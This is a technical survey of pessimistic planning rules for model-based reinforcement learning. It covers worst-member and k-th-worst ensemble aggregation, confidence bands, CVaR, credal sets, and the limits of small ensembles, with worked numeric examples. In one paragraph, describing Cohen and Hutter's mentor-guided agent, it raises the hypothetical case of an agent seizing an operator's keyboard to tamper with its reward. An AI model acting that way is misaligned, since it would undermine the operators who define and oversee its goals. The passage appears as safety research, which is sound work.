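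Their alternative starts with a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible models. At each step, the agent draws N candidate models at random from this belief. For each candidate, it works out the expected value of the next state, and it then uses the k-th lowest of these N values. (N here is the number of candidates drawn. The ensemble itself can be much larger.) The value Q of taking action a in state s is

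Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[k-th lowest of V₁, …, V_N],

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, Vᵢ is the expected value of the next state under candidate i, and E is the average over random draws. Guo and colleagues prove that applying this formula repeatedly makes the values converge, whatever values the agent starts from.

To see how the rule behaves, apply it once to the whole returns in the example, drawing candidates from the five members with replacement:

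| Plan | Worst member | Second-worst of 10 draws | Second-worst of 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9.38 | 9.74 |
| B | 8 | 8.85 | 10.34 |
| C | 0 | 6.01 | 11.80 |
| D | 9.4 | 9.40 | 9.49 |

With ten draws, the planner still picks D, narrowly ahead of A, but with five it picks C. Member 5's prediction of zero now affects C's score only if the agent draws that member at least twice, which happens in 26% of cases with five draws and 62% with ten. Reducing member 5's influence in this way helps only if its prediction is wrong.

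Averaging the k-th lowest value over random draws is the same as reweighting the belief and then taking an ordinary average. Let F be the fraction of the belief that gives a lower value than a particular model does. For that model to come k-th among the N candidates, k − 1 of the others must give lower values, each with probability F, and the remaining N − k must give higher ones, each with probability 1 − F. Its weight is therefore multiplied by a factor proportional to

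F^(k−1) × (1 − F)^(N−k).

This factor is largest where F = (k − 1)/(N − 1). Guo and colleagues used N = 10 and k = 2 in their main experiments, which puts the peak at 1/9, or about the 11th percentile. A model at the median gets about a twentieth of the peak weight, and the very worst models get almost none. When k = 1, the peak moves to F = 0, so the worst models count most, but others still have some influence.

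A monotonicity theorem shows that, for any fixed policy, raising k with N unchanged never lowers the values, and raising N with k unchanged never raises them, so the designer knows which way each setting works. In an ordinary robust Markov decision process, the chosen probability is much less closely related to the actual caution, as the 90% example showed.

The formula reduces to two familiar methods in limiting cases. With N = k = 1, the agent uses one randomly drawn model at each step, which is the usual way to use an ensemble without a penalty. As N grows without limit while (k − 1)/(N − 1) stays fixed at δ, all the weight concentrates on the model at the δ quantile, which gives a form of robust planning.

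Guo and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets of recorded behaviour from three simulated robots, using 100 networks as the belief. They trained a policy offline, as MOPO does, instead of searching for a plan at each step. Their method averaged 88.2 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The strongest earlier method, EDAC, scored 85.2. It uses an ensemble of value functions without a world model, and its settings were tuned for each task. MOReL, which uses a world model and cuts off rollouts where the members disagree too much, scored 65.1. These methods differ in many ways besides the aggregation rule, so the averages don't show how much the rule contributed.

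A smaller experiment isolates the rule better. It varied k and N on one dataset per robot, and compared the agent's own pessimistic estimate of its score with its actual score:

| Rule | Hopper: estimated, actual | Walker: estimated, actual | Half-cheetah: estimated, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10 | 91.6, 106.2 | 33.3, 82.6 | 63.1, 70.7 |
| Second-worst of 10 | 105.2, 106.8 | 77.2, 94.2 | 67.3, 75.6 |
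| Third-worst of 10 | 106.6, 90.8 | 82.5, 105.1 | 70.1, 77.3 |
| Second-worst of 5 | 108.6, 90.2 | 101.7, 112.7 | 69.5, 79.8 |

The walker results support the objection to the plain minimum. Planning against the worst of ten gave an estimate far below the actual score, and moving to the third-worst raised the actual score by more than 22 points. On the hopper, the same change lowered the score from 106.2 to 90.8 and made it vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5. The estimate also exceeded the actual score, so it was no longer a lower bound. The right amount of pessimism differed between robots, and the method provides no way to determine it in advance.

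Redrawing the candidates at every step mattered less. When Guo and colleagues drew ten networks once and kept them throughout training, scores fell by 0.6 on the hopper, 4.1 on the walker and 2.5 on the half-cheetah. An ordinary ensemble of ten with the second-worst rule would therefore get most of the benefit. Choosing the k-th worst model afresh at each step also allows the pessimistic model to change along a rollout (see the section on long horizons).

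### The worst model inside a confidence band

Another way to repair the guarantee is to consider more models than the ensemble contains. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a system called RH-UCRL. They take the members' average prediction for the next state, draw a band around it, and let an imaginary opponent choose any next state inside the band:

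next state = mean + β × η × spread.

The constant β sets the width of the band. The opponent chooses η between −1 and 1, separately for each coordinate of the state, and may choose differently in every situation. The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest expected return the opponent can force it to have.

The band can contain dangers that no member predicts. In the earlier example of the ball and the post, suppose the post is at position 5, and one member predicts that the ball will pass at position 4 while another predicts position 6. The worst-member rule detects no collision, but with β = 1 the band runs from 4 to 6 and includes one. This caution is useful if the ball's true position lies between the two predictions, but unnecessary if the ball must pass clearly to one side of the post.

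A band can also exclude the worst member's prediction. If four members predict a position of 0 and the fifth predicts 10, the mean is 2 and the spread is 4. With β = 1, the band runs from −2 to 6, so it excludes the 10 and includes negative positions that no member predicted.

For the pessimistic value to be a true lower bound, the real dynamics must, with high probability, lie inside the band for all states and actions at once. Curi and colleagues can prove this for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give error bars with their predictions, if the real dynamics are smooth enough. For neural networks they have to assume it, but this assumption is much weaker than requiring one of the ensemble's networks to be exactly right. In their experiments they used an ensemble of five networks, rescaled the uncertainty of its one-step predictions to match held-out data, and set β to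 1.

Finding the worst point in the band takes more computation than the worst-member rule, because it requires a second optimisation, while the rule only compares N numbers. The theoretical guarantee also weakens quickly as the horizon H grows, because the bound on how far RH-UCRL falls short of the best robust policy contains a factor that is exponential in H.

RH-UCRL is only partly pessimistic. It learns by acting, so during training it chooses the agent's policy using an optimistic estimate, which encourages exploration. It uses the pessimistic estimate to train an adversary that disturbs the agent, for example by pushing on a robot's body. At the end, it returns the policy from training that had the highest pessimistic value.

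Curi and colleagues tested the final policies by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. On the inverted pendulum task, only RH-UCRL's policy kept the pendulum up. A variant whose adversary used the average estimate instead of the pessimistic one learned to balance during training but failed against the new adversary. This supports using pessimism to find harmful disturbances, but it is only indirect evidence about a planner whose main problem is errors in its own model.

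### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter ask what worst-case planning could achieve if computing power were unlimited. Their agent starts with a prior probability for each model in a very large class and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. (This β is unrelated to the band width in RH-UCRL.) It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over these models.

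The probabilities can change which plan wins, an effect that an ordinary ensemble can't reproduce. Suppose members 1 to 4 in the example each have a probability of 24%, and member 5 has 4%. With β = 0.95, the first four members are enough because their probabilities total 96%, so plan C scores 16 and wins. With β = 0.97, the agent must include member 5, so C falls to 0 and D wins. Under the worst-member rule, a network that fits the data badly can rule out a plan as easily as one that fits well.

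A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it could stay ignorant forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour from its current beliefs, and calculates the return the mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case return is zero.

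Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

- In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's.
- The probability that the agent asks the mentor for help falls towards zero.
- For any event that has never happened, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time.

The last result, the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, covers events that the designers never thought of or can't define, provided that some model in the agent's class could detect them.

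The proof uses an imaginary model that behaves exactly like the real world until a given event E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If β is high enough, the imaginary model stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent either finds a plan that scores above zero or hands the choice to the mentor.

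The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of the imaginary world divided by w. The bound can demand extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true world becomes much more probable before the agent takes over. Raising w to 0.5 would lower the required β to 0.999995.

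The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent that avoids unprecedented disasters in this way will also avoid unprecedented successes, unless the mentor brings them about first. The agent can still improve on the mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

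Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an agent thinks its reward could be either the number an operator types into a computer or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would judge this plan by the less favourable of the two.

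These guarantees require strong assumptions. The true world must be in the agent's class of models. Cohen and Hutter can make this nearly certain by including every computable world, but that makes the calculations intractable. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks, and its behaviour must match one of the agent's models. The safety theorem doesn't restrict the mentor's actions, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause one. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that the total loss can't be bounded in general, because some environments contain traps that an agent can't escape.

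The safety proof for this agent relies on one of its models predicting that E ends all reward. A planner with five neural networks isn't guaranteed to have such a model. That prediction fits the data as well as the truth does, but ordinary training doesn't push any network toward it. If all five networks predict that an untried action will go well, the lowest of their predicted rewards will be high, and the planner will take the action.

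## Averaging the worst outcomes: conditional value at risk over sampled rollouts

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of a plan's outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst outcome, so it covers the range between averaging and the worst-member rule.

The definition builds on value at risk (VaR), which is a quantile. If a plan's return is a random quantity Z, its VaR at level α is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least α. When Z has a continuous distribution,

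CVaR_α(Z) = average of Z over the cases where Z ≤ VaR_α(Z).

The CVaR estimate from N sampled returns is the average of the lowest αN. If αN isn't a whole number, the last return included gets a fractional weight. With five returns and α = 0.5, for example, the estimate is the sum of the two lowest returns and half of the third-lowest, divided by 2.5. Many programs round αN up instead.

With α = 0.4, the CVaR estimate is the average of a plan's two lowest predictions. Plan A scores 9.5, B scores 9, C scores 8 and D scores 9.4, so the planner picks A. The VaR at the same level is just the second-lowest prediction. The plans then score 10, 10, 16 and 9.4, so the planner would pick C. Member 5's prediction of zero for C lies below the quantile, so its exact value doesn't affect the VaR. If member 5 predicted −100, C's VaR would still be 16, but its CVaR would fall to −42.

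The choice of α matters as much as κ and λ did for the two penalties. The planner picks D when α is below 1/3, A between 1/3 and 1/2, and C above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, A, B and C all score 9.6. Rounding αN up breaks the tie in favor of C, which then scores 10.67, so the choice of plan can depend on details of the estimator when the ensemble is small.

### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR has a second definition, called its dual form, which connects it to errors in the model. Imagine an adversary who changes the probabilities of the outcomes before the planner takes the average. The adversary may multiply any outcome's probability by a factor ξ between 0 and 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest average the adversary can produce:

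CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

In the example, each member starts with a probability of 0.2. At α = 0.4 the largest factor is 2.5, so the adversary can raise a member's probability to 0.5. The adversary gets the lowest score by putting 0.5 on each of the two lowest predictions, which gives the same score as averaging them.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this idea to tasks with many steps. At every step, an adversary multiplies the probabilities of the possible next states by factors of its choice, but the product of the factors along any trajectory can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.25, the adversary can make one bad transition four times as likely, or two bad transitions twice as likely each. The paper proves that the CVaR of the total return equals the worst expected return under such changes. A planner that maximises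 CVaR therefore also protects against a limited amount of error in the model's probabilities. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on this connection.

The adversary has one budget for the whole trajectory. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead takes CVaR separately at every step, over the costs of 200 particles, which gives the adversary a new budget each time (see the section on long horizons).

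But the adversary can only multiply the probabilities of outcomes, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. Like the worst-member rule, CVaR therefore can't protect against a crash that no member predicts.

### Why a better outcome never lowers the score

The dual form also shows why CVaR, unlike both penalties, never lowers a plan's score when one of its outcomes improves. For any fixed choice of factors, the score is a weighted average with no negative weights, so raising one outcome can't lower it. CVaR is the minimum of these averages over all allowed choices, so it can't fall either. For example, if a plan has five predictions of 10 and one of them rises to 30, CVaR at α = 0.4 stays at 10, whereas the LCB with κ = 1 falls from 10 to 6.

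This property, monotonicity, is one of four that define a coherent risk measure, a term that Artzner and three co-authors introduced in finance in 1999. For returns, the other three are:

- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.
- Doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- The score of two gambles taken together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never looks harmful.

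CVaR and the worst-member rule have all four properties. The LCB lacks monotonicity, and the variance penalty lacks both monotonicity and the doubling property. VaR lacks the last property. Suppose two independent bets each lose 100 with a probability of 4% and otherwise pay nothing. At α = 0.05, each bet alone has a VaR of zero, but the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, which is above 5%, so the pair has a VaR of −100.

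CVaR is coherent, but it doesn't depend on outcomes above the tail, so it gives the same value to five tens as to four tens and a 30. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, showed that several policies can share the best CVaR in a task, and developed an algorithm that chooses the one among them with the highest average return. Here, that tie-break would favour the plan with the 30.

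### Five rules and four different choices

These are the scores of the four plans under every rule so far, with the winner in the last row:

| Plan | Mean | LCB (κ = 1) | Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | Worst member | CVaR (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.37 | 9.96 | 9 | 9.5 |
| B | 12 | 9.17 | 11.20 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 12.8 | 6.40 | 8.70 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 6.80 | 9.30 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Choice | C | A | B | D | A |

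Plan C has the highest mean because its four predictions of 16 outweigh its one prediction of zero. Plan D ranks first under the worst-member rule because its lowest prediction is higher than that of any other plan. Plan B ranks first under the variance penalty because the penalty for its moderate spread is smaller than its two-point lead over A in the mean.

The LCB and CVaR both favour A. The LCB does so because the ensemble members' predictions for A nearly agree. CVaR ranks A above D because A's second-lowest prediction is 10, compared with 9.4 for D, and this difference just outweighs A's lower minimum.

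For a normal distribution, CVaR at α = 0.4 equals the mean minus 0.97 times the spread, almost exactly the LCB with κ = 1. The two scores are close for A and B, whose predictions are roughly symmetrical. They differ most for D, where the LCB subtracts 5.2 because of member 5's high prediction, while CVaR leaves that prediction out.

### Averaging within members or pooling their particles

When the members also predict noise, as in PETS, the particles that follow one member end up with different returns. There are then two ways to apply CVaR:

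- Average each member's particles first, then take CVaR over the N averages. Good and bad luck cancel within each member, so the score falls mainly when members disagree.
- Pool the particles from all members and average the worst fraction α of the pool, whichever member they came from.

Suppose an ensemble has five members with 20 particles each, and α = 0.2. For one plan, members 1 to 4 each predict a return of 20 in 15 particles and zero in the other five, an average of 15. Member 5 predicts either the same returns or a return of 4 in all 20 of its particles.

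| | Member 5 agrees | Member 5 predicts 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 15 | 12.8 |
| CVaR over the members' averages | 15 | 4 |
| CVaR over the pooled particles | 0 | 0 |

The pooled score is zero in both cases. Members 1 to 4 supply enough zeros to fill the tail, which is the worst 20 of the 100 particles, so member 5's disagreement has no effect. At α = 0.25, the disagreement even raises the pooled score from 0 to 0.8, because five of member 5's fours replace zeros in the tail.

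Pooling works better when noise is small compared with disagreement. If every particle for plan C stayed within one unit of its member's prediction, the worst 20 would all come from member 5, and both methods would give nearly the same score.

Rigter notes that guarding against bad models while averaging over chance outcomes suits a policy that will run many times, because good and bad runs cancel out. Pooling the two risks is better when a single bad run would be very harmful, whatever the cause.

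One drawback of averaging first is that the planner has to estimate each member's average from a limited number of particles. In the example, the average of 20 particles drawn at random from one of the first four members has a standard error of about 1.9. Even if all five members agreed, the lowest of their sampled averages would typically be about two units below the true average of 15.

### EPOpt: training on the worst tenth of simulators

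In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a robot's policy using CVaR over an ensemble of physics simulators rather than learned networks. The simulators differed in physical properties such as the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, which the researchers drew from distributions they had chosen.

Each round of training drew 240 simulators and ran the current policy for one 1,000-step rollout in each. It then improved the policy using only the worst 10% of the rollouts, or 24. The stated objective is the mean of the expected returns in the worst tenth of simulators, which averages over the randomness within each simulator. But the algorithm selects single rollouts, so an ordinary simulator can enter the worst tenth because of an unlucky start. With one rollout per simulator, CVaR over simulators can't be separated from CVaR over individual rollouts.

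Training on such a small fraction of the rollouts from the start made learning unstable. A policy improves partly by repeating what worked in its best attempts, and keeping only the worst rollouts discards those attempts. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the rollouts for the first few rounds.

In tests on the hopper, policies trained with a single body mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained on the worst tenth of simulators, with masses centred on 6, succeeded at almost every mass tested and lost almost no performance. When four physical properties varied, training on the worst tenth also produced a policy that worked over a wider range of masses and friction levels than one trained on all the rollouts. This suggests that CVaR adds a benefit beyond that of having an ensemble.

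In another test, every simulator used a mass of 6 and only the other properties varied. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Pessimism about some errors can therefore help with others that the ensemble doesn't represent.

These results depend on the researchers deliberately making the ensemble broad enough to come close to the test conditions. When they started with simulators far from the target, they had to adjust the ensemble using data from the target environment. After five trajectories, the policy could hop forward without falling.

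### CARL: planning on the worse half of the particles

CARL, the cautious version of PETS from Zhang and colleagues, uses the pooled form of CVaR with α = 0.5. The published formula sums the returns of the worse half of the particles but divides by the total number of particles, which gives half the CVaR and doesn't affect the ranking.

The agent first practised in many versions of a task without knowing which version it was in, so differences between the versions appeared as uncertainty in its predictions. It then had to adapt to a new version in which a catastrophe, such as a collision, ended the attempt. The researchers compared CVaR with plain averaging, and with a planner that averages returns but subtracts a very large penalty based on how many ensemble members predict a catastrophe with probability above one half. All three planners kept retraining their models on the new data.

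| Task | Practice conditions | Hardest test | CVaR compared with plain averaging | Catastrophe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Length 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Higher return, with failures in nearly every attempt | Similar to CVaR |
| Half-cheetah | One joint disabled at random | A different joint disabled | About 750, against nearly 1,200 | About 1,400, with the fewest catastrophes |
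| Driving around a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | Width 0.2 | Both hit the road's edge in nearly every attempt | The only method to complete the turn |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | Similar reward, but more drops | Higher reward and fewer drops |

CVaR clearly beat plain averaging on only one of the four tasks. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the half-cheetah result that caution about low reward wasn't enough to keep the robot's head off the ground. One likely reason is that catastrophes didn't end the attempt during practice. CVaR can protect an agent only from losses that appear in the predicted return, and the half-cheetah's predicted returns, which covered only ten steps, didn't include the reward it would lose if the attempt stopped early.

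The catastrophe penalty requires someone to label which states are catastrophic during practice. The experiment used only the pooled form of CVaR, so it doesn't show whether averaging within each member first would have done better.

### 1R2R: one rule for noise and disagreement

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) treats pooling as an advantage. Its method, 1R2R, trains a policy from a fixed dataset and applies the same caution to both kinds of uncertainty.

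At each step of an imagined rollout, 1R2R draws ten possible next states from the combined predictions of five networks. It ranks them by estimated value and changes their probabilities as the adversary in CVaR's dual form would. With α = 0.5, the five worst states each get a probability of 0.2 and the others get zero. 1R2R then draws the next state using these new probabilities and adds the step to the policy's training data.

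A simple case shows how the two sources of uncertainty combine. Suppose each network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, the networks' means are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E, and value changes by K for each unit of change in the state. The variances from noise and disagreement then add, and the CVaR of the next state's value is

V − c × |K| × √(σ_E² + σ_A²),

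where V is the value at the average predicted state and c depends only on α. For instance, c is 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 0.80 at α = 0.5. In this case CVaR is a lower confidence bound whose spread includes the noise.

Noise can hide disagreement even without filling the tail completely, because the total spread is the square root of the summed variances. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, a disagreement of 5 lowers the score by 8.8 if there is no noise. If the noise is 12, the same disagreement raises the total spread only from 12 to 13, which lowers the score by a further 1.8.

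Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-step task. Maximizing the plain average selects an action far outside the data, where the networks' predictions are wrong. Maximizing CVaR at α = 0.1 avoids that action, but it also avoids the action within the data that has the highest average return, because its outcome is noisy, and selects a steadier one. If the goal is the highest average return, avoiding the action outside the data helps, but choosing the steadier action lowers the return.

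On the standard simulated robots, where the environment was deterministic, 1R2R was competitive with the strongest earlier methods. Without the reweighting, training diverged on several of the 12 datasets. On the hopper with data from a partly trained agent, reweighting raised the score from 55.3 to 92.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. These results support using CVaR against model error. However, the researchers chose α for each dataset by trying policies in the real environment, which an agent limited to recorded data can't do.

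Two noisy tasks help show where the benefit comes from. In one, the agent must exchange currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it sets drug doses for simulated HIV patients whose response varies. The goal in both is a high average return over the worst 10% of real runs.

| Version | Currency: worst 10% | Currency: all runs | HIV: worst 10% | HIV: all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
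| Ensemble with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Single model with CVaR | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Ensemble without CVaR | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

On the currency task, CVaR doubled the score in the worst runs and lowered the average score by about a fifth. A single model did almost as well as the ensemble, so nearly all of this effect came from caution about noise. On the HIV task, the full method was best on both measures, but the two reduced versions varied so much between training runs that the size of the ensemble's contribution is unclear.

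Rigter and colleagues also pushed the hopper and the walker with random forces. The scores are again averages over the worst 10% of runs, combined across both robots and two strengths of force. With data from a partly trained agent's whole learning history, 1R2R scored 43, compared with 31 without reweighting and 36 for the best of the other methods. With data from a mediocre policy, 1R2R scored 31, compared with 37 for CQL, which has no world model. With a mixture of mediocre and expert data, 1R2R scored 37 and CQL scored 59. The researchers suggest that world-model methods perform less well on such mixtures.

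They also tried 15 networks instead of five, and 50 candidate states instead of ten, on the walker. Neither change brought a consistent improvement.

### The worst plausible model, with CVaR inside each

A planner can also keep the two kinds of caution separate. It can calculate the CVaR of a plan's outcomes under each plausible model, then use the lowest result:

score = min over plausible models m of CVaR_α(return under m).

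*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) develops a rule of this kind. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. A larger set makes the rule more cautious about uncertainty in the model, and a smaller α makes it more cautious about randomness in the outcomes. Setting α = 1 gives the worst expected return over the set, as in the worst-member rule, while a set with one distribution gives ordinary CVaR.

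Their driving experiment shows why CVaR under a single estimated model can fail. A car must cross a small grid. The direct route takes eight steps and has an expected reward of 20.4, but it passes through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always earns 14.

The car plans from records of 1,000 crossings of each ordinary cell but only one to 50 crossings of each hazardous cell. A crash probability counts as plausible if it makes the records at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After one crossing without a crash, every probability up to 85% is plausible. The limit falls to 21% after eight crossings without a crash and 9% after 20.

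Löhr and colleagues compared three planners on 150 random datasets, with 1,000 drives for each. The planner that maximised expected reward under the best-fitting probabilities nearly always took the direct route. Adding CVaR at α = 0.1 made the car avoid the hazard once the records contained enough crashes. Before that, the estimated crash probability was zero, and CVaR had no bad outcome to give more weight to. The planner that used the credal set took the detour every time and never crashed. (Its objective was slightly more cautious than the formula above, because it fixed the threshold for a bad outcome before choosing the worst model.)

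The pattern was the same on a larger map, where the direct route had a 13.5% chance of a crash. With 90 records per hazardous cell, the planner with CVaR but no credal set still drove through the hazard on 73% of the datasets. It became safe at 167 records, while the credal planner was safe from the start.

The amount of reward given up for this safety depends on the task. On the small map, the credal planner earned 14 per drive, compared with an average of 19.1 for the planner that maximised expected reward. On the larger map, the detour's expected return was only 3% lower than the direct route's. An agent that maximised only average reward would take the direct route on both maps if it knew the true crash probabilities, so part of the credal planner's caution is aversion to bad luck and would remain with perfect data.

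The rule also needs plenty of data about the safe option. With 1,000 records per cell, the 25 ordinary cells along the small map's detour have a combined crash probability of 4.6% in the worst plausible case. With only 50 records per cell, that probability rises to 61%, even though no car has ever crashed there.

Löhr and colleagues also tested a credal set bounded by the lowest and highest probabilities that an ensemble of ten networks gave each diagnosis. In their simulated hospital, sending home a patient with sepsis carried the largest penalty. Combining this set with CVaR reduced the penalty in the worst cases, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the average penalty. A set based on how many similar patients the training data contained did better, lowering the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 while raising the average over all patients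 only from 1.63 to 1.97.

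## What three to ten members can and cannot tell the planner

The ensembles behind these rules are usually small. PETS uses five networks. 1R2R trains seven and uses the five that predict best on held-out data. Rigter and colleagues copied this choice from earlier work to keep their comparison fair, but they note that larger ensembles estimate uncertainty better. *MOBODY* (2025), which learns partly from data recorded under different physics, uses seven. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) traced the habit of training seven and using five to MBPO, the method MOPO builds on, and found no justification for it there.

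To see how much so few members can reveal, suppose that the models consistent with the data predict normally distributed returns for a plan, with standard deviation σ, and that each member is an independent draw from these models. This is generous, because networks trained on the same data often share errors (see the section on what disagreement misses). The table gives the results for ensembles of different sizes:

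| | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the lowest prediction | −0.85σ | −1.16σ | −1.54σ | −2.51σ |
| Chance that a member comes from the worst tenth | 27% | 41% | 65% | almost 100% |
| Average spread | 0.72σ | 0.84σ | 0.92σ | 0.99σ |
| Typical error of the spread, as a share of its average | 52% | 36% | 24% | 7% |
| Furthest a member can lie from the mean, in spreads | 1.41 | 2 | 3 | 9.95 |

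### Adding members makes the worst-member rule harsher

The numbers in the first row match those for the optimizer's curse, because taking the lowest of N members mirrors taking the highest of N plans. The worst-member rule has no explicit constant, but N acts as one, because going from five members to ten increases the average penalty by about a third.

This can change the planner's choice even when the plans and the data stay the same. Suppose one plan has a mean of 12 and a σ of 3, and another has a mean of 10 and a σ of 1. With three members, their worst-member scores average 9.46 and 9.15, so the first plan is ahead. With five members, they average 8.51 and 8.84, so the second plan is ahead.

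As N grows, the minimum keeps falling without limit, but the average penalties of the other rules level off. Between five and ten members, the average penalty of an LCB with κ = 1 rises from 0.84σ to 0.92σ, and it never exceeds σ. For CVaR at α = 0.4, it rises from 0.83σ to 0.89σ over the same range and approaches 0.97σ as more members are added.

### What a small ensemble leaves out

The chance that at least one of N members comes from the worst tenth of plausible models is 1 − 0.9^N, whatever the shape of the distribution. With five members, that chance is 41%. A 95% chance requires 29 members, or 299 for the worst hundredth.

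Suppose one plausible model in ten predicts a crash that cuts a plan's return from 16 to zero. In 59% of five-member ensembles, no member predicts the crash, so all five predict 16, the spread is zero, and every rule in this report scores the plan at 16. In another 33%, exactly one member predicts it, and the predictions are the same as for plan C. Whether the plan looks safe or risky therefore depends on which models happen to be in the ensemble.

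CVaR can't recover the missing part of the tail. With N members, the worst fraction α contains at most one member whenever α is at most 1/N, so CVaR equals the lowest prediction. For five members, α = 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 all give the same score. If the predictions come from a normal distribution, that score lies on average 1.16σ below the mean, while the distribution's true CVaR at α = 0.05 lies 2.06σ below.

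Simulating more particles per member doesn't help with this, because the planner still has only five models. Using 2,000 particles instead of 20 gives a more precise average for each member and a fuller sample of the noise it predicts.

Larger ensembles are possible. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models and samples a smaller active group from it, much as Guo and colleagues did. Both methods use the models to train a policy in advance, and in the 2026 method only the policy runs when the agent acts. By contrast, when a planner scores every candidate plan with every member, each extra member adds computation at every time step.

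### The spread of five members is a rough estimate

With five members, the spread is too small on average, at 0.84σ, because it measures deviations from the members' own mean, which shifts towards their predictions. It also varies widely, falling between 0.38σ and 1.38σ in 90% of cases, so one of two equally uncertain plans can easily appear twice as uncertain as the other.

A planner that searches many plans will tend to find ones on which the ensemble members agree by accident. Among 100 independent plans that all have the same σ, there is an 89% chance that the members' spread on at least one is below 0.3σ. A lower confidence bound barely penalises that plan, so the optimizer's curse affects the spread as well as the mean.

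Statisticians have a standard correction for small samples. Suppose a designer wants only a 5% chance that one more model, drawn in the same way, would predict less than the LCB. If the mean and σ were known, the right κ would be 1.645. When the planner has to estimate both from N members, it becomes

κ = t × √((N+1)/(N−1)),

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives 4.13 for three members, 2.61 for five and 2.03 for ten. Using 1.645 with five members would give a 12.5% chance instead of 5%.

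### Scoring below every prediction

The last row of the table holds for any distribution. No member can lie more than √(N−1) spreads from the mean.

The lowest of N members can lie at most √(N−1) times the spread below the mean. Suppose it lies d below. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the other N − 1 deviations must add up to d. Their squares add up to at least d²/(N−1), the value reached when the deviations are all equal. Adding the lowest member's own d² gives a total of at least d² × N/(N−1). The squared spread is this total divided by N, so it is at least d²/(N−1), which gives the limit on d.

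A member reaches this limit when all the others agree, as member 5 does for plan C.

If five members don't all agree, any LCB with κ above 2 gives a lower score than the worst-member rule. EfficientTDMPC uses eight estimates, which raises that limit to 2.65. Its default corresponds to a κ of about 3.5, so its score is below all eight estimates whenever they differ. A variance penalty with λ = 0.1 and five members is certain to give a score below all five once the spread exceeds 20.

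The worst-member rule, its k-th-worst variant and CVaR always stay within the range of the ensemble's predictions, so they can't go below the lowest one, even though another model might. If six models are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to give the lowest prediction, so the sixth has a one-in-six chance of predicting less than all of the first five. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 19 existing members. Only the two penalties based on the spread can go below the lowest prediction, but how far they should go depends on an assumed distribution.

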